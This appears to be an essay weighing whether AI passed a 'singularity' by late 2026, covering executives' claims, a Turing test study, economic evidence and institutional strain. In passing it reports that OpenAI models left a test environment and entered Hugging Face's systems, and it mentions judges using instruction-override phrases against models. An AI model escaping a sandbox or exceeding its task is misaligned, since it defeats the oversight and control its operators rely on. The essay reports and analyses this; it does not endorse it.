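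Oil states are perhaps the nearest comparison, because their governments can fund themselves from oil instead of their citizens' work. Many of them give their citizens comfortable incomes and very little say in government. But Norway was already a stable democracy with strong courts and unions when it found large oil fields in 1969, and its voters have kept control of the money. If AI profits work in a similar way, much may depend on whether people secure a claim to the money and power over those who manage it before institutions stop needing their labour.

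## What has happened as AI passed its recent thresholds?

AI has already passed some of the thresholds that people once expected to mark the singularity, so the debate over whether people can adapt to AI can now draw on its own short record as well as on earlier cases such as weavers and electric motors. Two heads of AI companies have also announced that the singularity is here.

### "We are in the Singularity"

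Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, was the first to announce the singularity, claiming early in 2026 that "we have entered the Singularity" and that "2026 is the year of the Singularity" (Electrek, 2026). On a podcast that LaPresse (2026) covered in January, he called it "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". By the end of that month, according to Fortune (2026), he saw only its "very early stages" in Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write to one another. In July, he returned to the stronger claim, saying "We are in the Singularity."

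Sam Altman agreed that month, telling the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI.

Neither Altman nor Musk was describing Vinge's opaque wall. Altman predicted that the singularity would be "hugely positive" and said that, for the first time in more than a decade, he was thinking about what comes next. He could do neither if he saw nothing beyond the singularity. Musk's "point of no return" is a claim about control, and it fits badly with what he wrote in September, after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. According to the forecasting newsletter Telling the Future, Altman supported the proposal and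 Musk replied, "Dario is right." People may want more time before something they cannot avoid, but those who call for a slowdown usually think there is still a choice.

Both men also had a financial motive, which is a reason to ask for evidence but doesn't make their claims false. xAI had just closed a $20 billion funding round when Musk spoke in January. In 2024 he had predicted that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas, would arrive by 2025, and he later moved the date to 2026. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus traces Musk's claims of this kind back to 2017 and complains that nobody knows what "singularity" means.

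A writer for Fair Observer, citing Musk's January post, drew a much darker conclusion from the same announcement. The writer says that the most decisive moment in human history seems to be arriving, and expects people to become to AI what chickens are to people. This is similar to Vinge's goldfish comparison, but adds the idea that people would be farmed. The prediction depends on AI continuing to improve exponentially while people stay as they are.

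### Frozen weights and borrowed goals

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter replied to Altman within days in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). They define the singularity by two features, which they attribute to Vinge: the machine repeatedly improves itself, and its intelligence exceeds that of humans. They argue that today's systems have neither.

Their first argument is that a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, stay fixed while people use it, so the models that entered Hugging Face's systems learned nothing from doing so. That is correct, but an intelligence explosion does not require a model to rewrite itself. In Good's argument, a machine designs a better machine, and the first one need not change. Engineers have likewise made chips far faster without altering their own brains. An intelligence explosion depends on how much of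 the work on the next model the current one does.

Riemer and Peter accept that models write code, tune prompts and generate training data. Their best argument is that people start and run the whole process. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that people still choose the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. Google DeepMind's October report on its own code also supports this. But the human share is shrinking quickly. Anthropic's models wrote 80% of its new code in May, according to Telling the Future, and over 90% of its code contributions in September, according to the company's securities filing. The argument fits the summer of 2026 but may not hold for long.

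The two researchers also say that AI systems have no goals of their own, because the software around an agent has to store its goal and feed it back in at every step. But where a goal is stored makes little difference to what the agent does to pursue it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions of the company's models as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". People had supplied those goals, and the models still did things the goals did not call for.

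Finally, Riemer and Peter object to the word "surpass" because human and machine abilities don't fall on a single scale. Vinge's later definition doesn't require one, since Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, wrote of creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". A machine that is better than people at every task surpasses them however the tasks are weighted. By that definition, Riemer and Peter are right that the singularity has not arrived, since they can point to tasks at which AI is still worse than a child.

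Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, suggested a different test to Quiroz-Gutierrez. He thinks the singularity would require an AI that sets its own goals, can sustain itself and has escaped human control. OpenAI's models had been working on a task that people assigned, and the company could shut them down. Jackson's test is sensible for judging danger but poor for identifying superhuman intelligence. The Slammer worm, which Vinge liked to mention, spread out of control without any intelligence, and people could still be able to shut down a machine that outthinks everyone.

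### A machine passes the Turing test

Alan Turing's imitation game is the most famous threshold that AI has passed. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first released in 2025), a judge questions a human and a machine at once for five minutes, then has to pick the human. A judge who can't tell them apart will pick the machine about half the time.

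The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online participants and analysed 1,023 games. They gave some models a "persona" prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Other models received only brief instructions to pass as human. The table gives the share of games in which judges picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both groups |
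|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

In five-minute games, judges picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human over a real person in 185 of 254 games, compared with about 127 expected from guessing. Because these games were short, typically only eight messages, the researchers ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each with GPT-5 and LLaMa. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that models passed as human at both lengths.

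Judges mostly made small talk and often cited a witness's writing style to justify their choices. They did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried stock phrases for overriding a model's instructions. Some decided a witness was human because it did not know something that "any AI should know". Kurzweil had predicted that a machine would need to hide its abilities to pass the Turing test, and this is roughly what happened.

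The response was muted. Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, called the test a measure of human gullibility and recalled Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. In 2014 its makers declared a historic victory that few people now remember. Bergen himself now thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", because AI already answers many questions faster and more accurately than people.

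Some critics had dismissed the test long before any machine passed it, so this is a less clear example of a wonder becoming routine than it seems. Marcus quotes Pat Hayes and Kenneth Ford, who wrote in 1995 that passing the test was not a sensible goal for AI, so they at least did not change their standard after a machine passed. The result was also easy to ignore because nobody's job or bank account depended on whether a machine could pass a laboratory version of the test.

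Much more depends on whether people can recognise machines outside the laboratory. Jones says that people who meet strangers online should be much less confident that they are talking to a human, and Bergen worries about bots that persuade people to hand over their social security numbers. People have got used to the idea of a machine that passes the Turing test, but they have adapted only if they have found other ways to tell whom they can trust.

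### A billion users and a small effect on output

More than a billion people now use AI, but it has changed the economy far less than that number suggests. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve working paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The effects on jobs and productivity appear small so far, and a recent rise in productivity growth probably has older causes.

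In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman, a former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates the boom's effect on demand. He ran the Federal Reserve's model of the economy with and without data centre construction. Construction alone raised US output by only about 0.3%, because companies import most of the equipment and imports don't add to national output. Construction and the stock market boom that accompanied it together raised output by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. These estimates come from one model and leave out any gain in productivity. Furman sees signs of such a gain but calls them "debatable and not large".

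In July, Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AI may lift yearly growth in output per hour from 1.5% to about 2.5%, and he rejected the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*). Output per hour doubles in 47 years at 1.5% growth, in 28 years at 2.5%, and in just over seven at 10%. The growth Furman forecasts would be a large improvement over a lifetime, but most people would hardly notice it from one year to the next.

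A small average gain can hide large changes at some firms, however. Furman divides firms into those that have lost productivity while they work out how to use AI, the majority that have not really started, and perhaps 10% that already gain a lot. If the successful 10% became 20% more productive, another 20% of firms lost 5%, and the rest stayed the same, the average gain across equal-sized firms would be only 1% (2% minus 1%). It would rise to 20% if every firm learned to do what the best ones do. The current figures therefore fit Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of slow diffusion, but we can infer little from them about how far diffusion will go.

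The economist Ilian Mihov told Yicai that the productivity growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from an "AI miracle", and that in 2026 the same workers with the same equipment were producing slightly less. He added that hospitals want more radiologists than before, even though AI can read scans, because each radiologist can now handle more of them.

In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, though the timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who moved on from call centres found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. Yet the industry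 association in the Philippines told *The Straits Times* that its firms had added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

A fall of 5.3% in almost three years is slow enough for many firms to manage by not replacing people who leave. The workers are adapting in that they find other work, but Altman predicts that adaptation will bring them something better than lower pay.

Familiarity with AI has not made people content with it either. In an AP-NORC poll of October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. People can use AI every day and still want its makers to slow down.

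### Institutions under strain

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a technology chief at Google, wrote in August that AI is advancing faster than democratic, economic and legal institutions can absorb it, according to Axios. The newsletter Telling the Future leaves open whether a singularity is coming but says society is unprepared for large numbers of intelligent agents. It compares this danger to the gravity near a black hole, which can tear a traveller apart before they reach the centre.

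Scientific publishing has already had to change its rules. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the website where many scientists post papers before journals review them, limited each person to two submissions a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, described the cap as a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363, and moderators were seeing more thin papers. According to *Times Higher Education*, arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, about 4% more. The cap can't stop growth that comes from more people submitting, but one month is too short to judge it.

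Computer security is under more pressure. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is at least eight times the earlier rate, though nobody knows how many of the breaches involved AI. The British agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but used no new methods, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Many organisations have not adopted it.

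Institutions acted earlier in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced jointly that each had used unreleased models to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not publish the methods or name the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public, but both brought forward their move to newer US standards to the first half of 2027.

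The newer standards were available because cryptographers had spent years preparing for a different threat, quantum computers. Without that work, the companies would have found the weaknesses before a replacement existed. If people do adapt successfully, that earlier work will be a large part of the reason.

### Vinge's symptoms, one by one

Vinge thought people could check whether the singularity was approaching. Vinge (2010) said in a talk that nobody had learned more about the world after the singularity, because its leading minds would be beyond us, but that the run-up should be easier to study. People can now check several of the symptoms he listed in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

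Vinge expected the singularity to loom larger over human affairs until the idea became commonplace. The idea is now so common that chief executives announce the singularity on podcasts.

**Other creative fields face the same problem as science-fiction writers.** Vinge heard comic-book writers worry about how to impress readers once technology made every visible effect ordinary. Mathematicians now have a similar worry, because a proof of a famous conjecture no longer shows that its author understands the subject.

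Machines have taken over higher-level work in programming, at least inside AI companies, and are increasingly doing so in AI research. Federal Reserve economists find that most firms elsewhere barely use AI.

Real technological unemployment has not arrived yet. Furman told Yicai that young workers and some industries showed signs of disruption, but that these had not spread widely.

Vinge predicted that radical ideas would spread faster through the wider culture. Technical ideas can now spread very quickly, as when researchers re-proved OpenAI's matrix result within weeks. The evidence for the wider culture is thinner, and Vinge's own idea of the singularity took about forty years to get from a magazine column to chief executives.

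Vinge predicted that the trigger would surprise even the researchers, and imagined them protesting that all their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they were only adjusting some parameters. The figures that AI companies have published show a steep climb, with no moment when a model suddenly woke up.

In 2007 Vinge also listed what people should see if no singularity was coming. Large software projects would fail so badly that companies abandoned them, demand for better hardware would fall, and chip makers would slow down even though physics still allowed progress. He called this the "Age of Failed Dreams". So far the opposite has happened. Furman expects data centre construction to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history, and Carollo and colleagues find that memory chip prices have risen.

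Demand could still fall for financial reasons. On 23 July the seven largest American technology companies lost about $800 billion in market value, as Alphabet and Tesla reported that they were spending more cash than they took in. A crash would produce one of Vinge's symptoms of failure even if the software worked.

The symptoms of a singularity seen so far are weaker evidence than they seem, because an ordinary technological revolution would produce most of them too. Suppose a coming singularity had a 90% chance of producing a given symptom, and an ordinary revolution had an 80% chance. Seeing the symptom would multiply the odds of a singularity by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Three independent symptoms like this would raise an initial 50% probability of a singularity to about 59%.

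Unemployment distinguishes the two cases better. Suppose it had a 50% chance of appearing by now if a singularity were coming, but only a 10% chance otherwise. Its absence would then multiply the odds of a singularity by 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, lowering a 59% estimate to 44%. These percentages are invented to show how one missing symptom can outweigh three that have appeared.

### Signs that would tell a break from a threshold

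A useful sign should be likely in one case and unlikely in the other. Four signs meet this standard reasonably well, and people could check them all from records.

| What to watch | If people are adapting | If there is a break | Record by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of AI and its effects | Forecasters make mistakes, correct their methods and improve | Errors fall on both sides, and no correction helps | No break seen. Most errors were underestimates, and Todd's corrected forecasts did better |
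| Results that AI finds | Specialists can explain them after months or years | Separate machines can teach one another an idea, but never a person | No break seen, though people have had the Riemann proof for only 15 days |
| Institutions | People repair one disruption before the next arrives | Disruptions arrive faster than people can repair them | Strain in publishing and security, but no general failure |
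| AI research | People choose the goals and check the results | Equal gains arrive at shorter and shorter intervals, with nobody steering | AI does a fast-growing share, but people still steer |

Only the second sign bears directly on Vinge's goldfish comparison, because failed forecasts would show that the future had become unpredictable, not that people couldn't understand it. The second sign also takes the longest to judge, since specialists who fail to understand something after one year may succeed after ten.

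For institutions, the useful measure is how the time between disruptions compares with the time a repair takes. Suppose every repair takes twelve months and people can manage only one at a time. If the gaps between disruptions are 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, people finish the first two repairs on time. When the fifth disruption arrives, in month 45, they are still working on the third repair and the fourth is waiting, even though no disruption was worse than the others. An institution in this position would keep adopting stopgaps and never replace them.

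Whether arXiv replaces its stopgap cap with something better or adds a second stopgap will help show how well it is adapting. For the cyberattacks, organisations will be catching up if the time they take to fix known weaknesses falls faster than the time attackers take to exploit them.

Public comfort would be a poor substitute for such records, as leaded petrol showed. The signs would also not help much in a hard takeoff, because forecasters would have no time for a second attempt. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, put the length of such a takeoff at a few days or even hours.

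The fourth sign would probably appear first inside the AI companies, which have stronger models than the public does and choose which figures to publish. In September, Amodei proposed that companies give outside safety organisations access to their internal models, and Altman committed OpenAI to doing so. With regular access, outsiders could repeat the same tests on each new model and see for themselves whether the gains were arriving at shorter intervals, instead of relying on a podcast.
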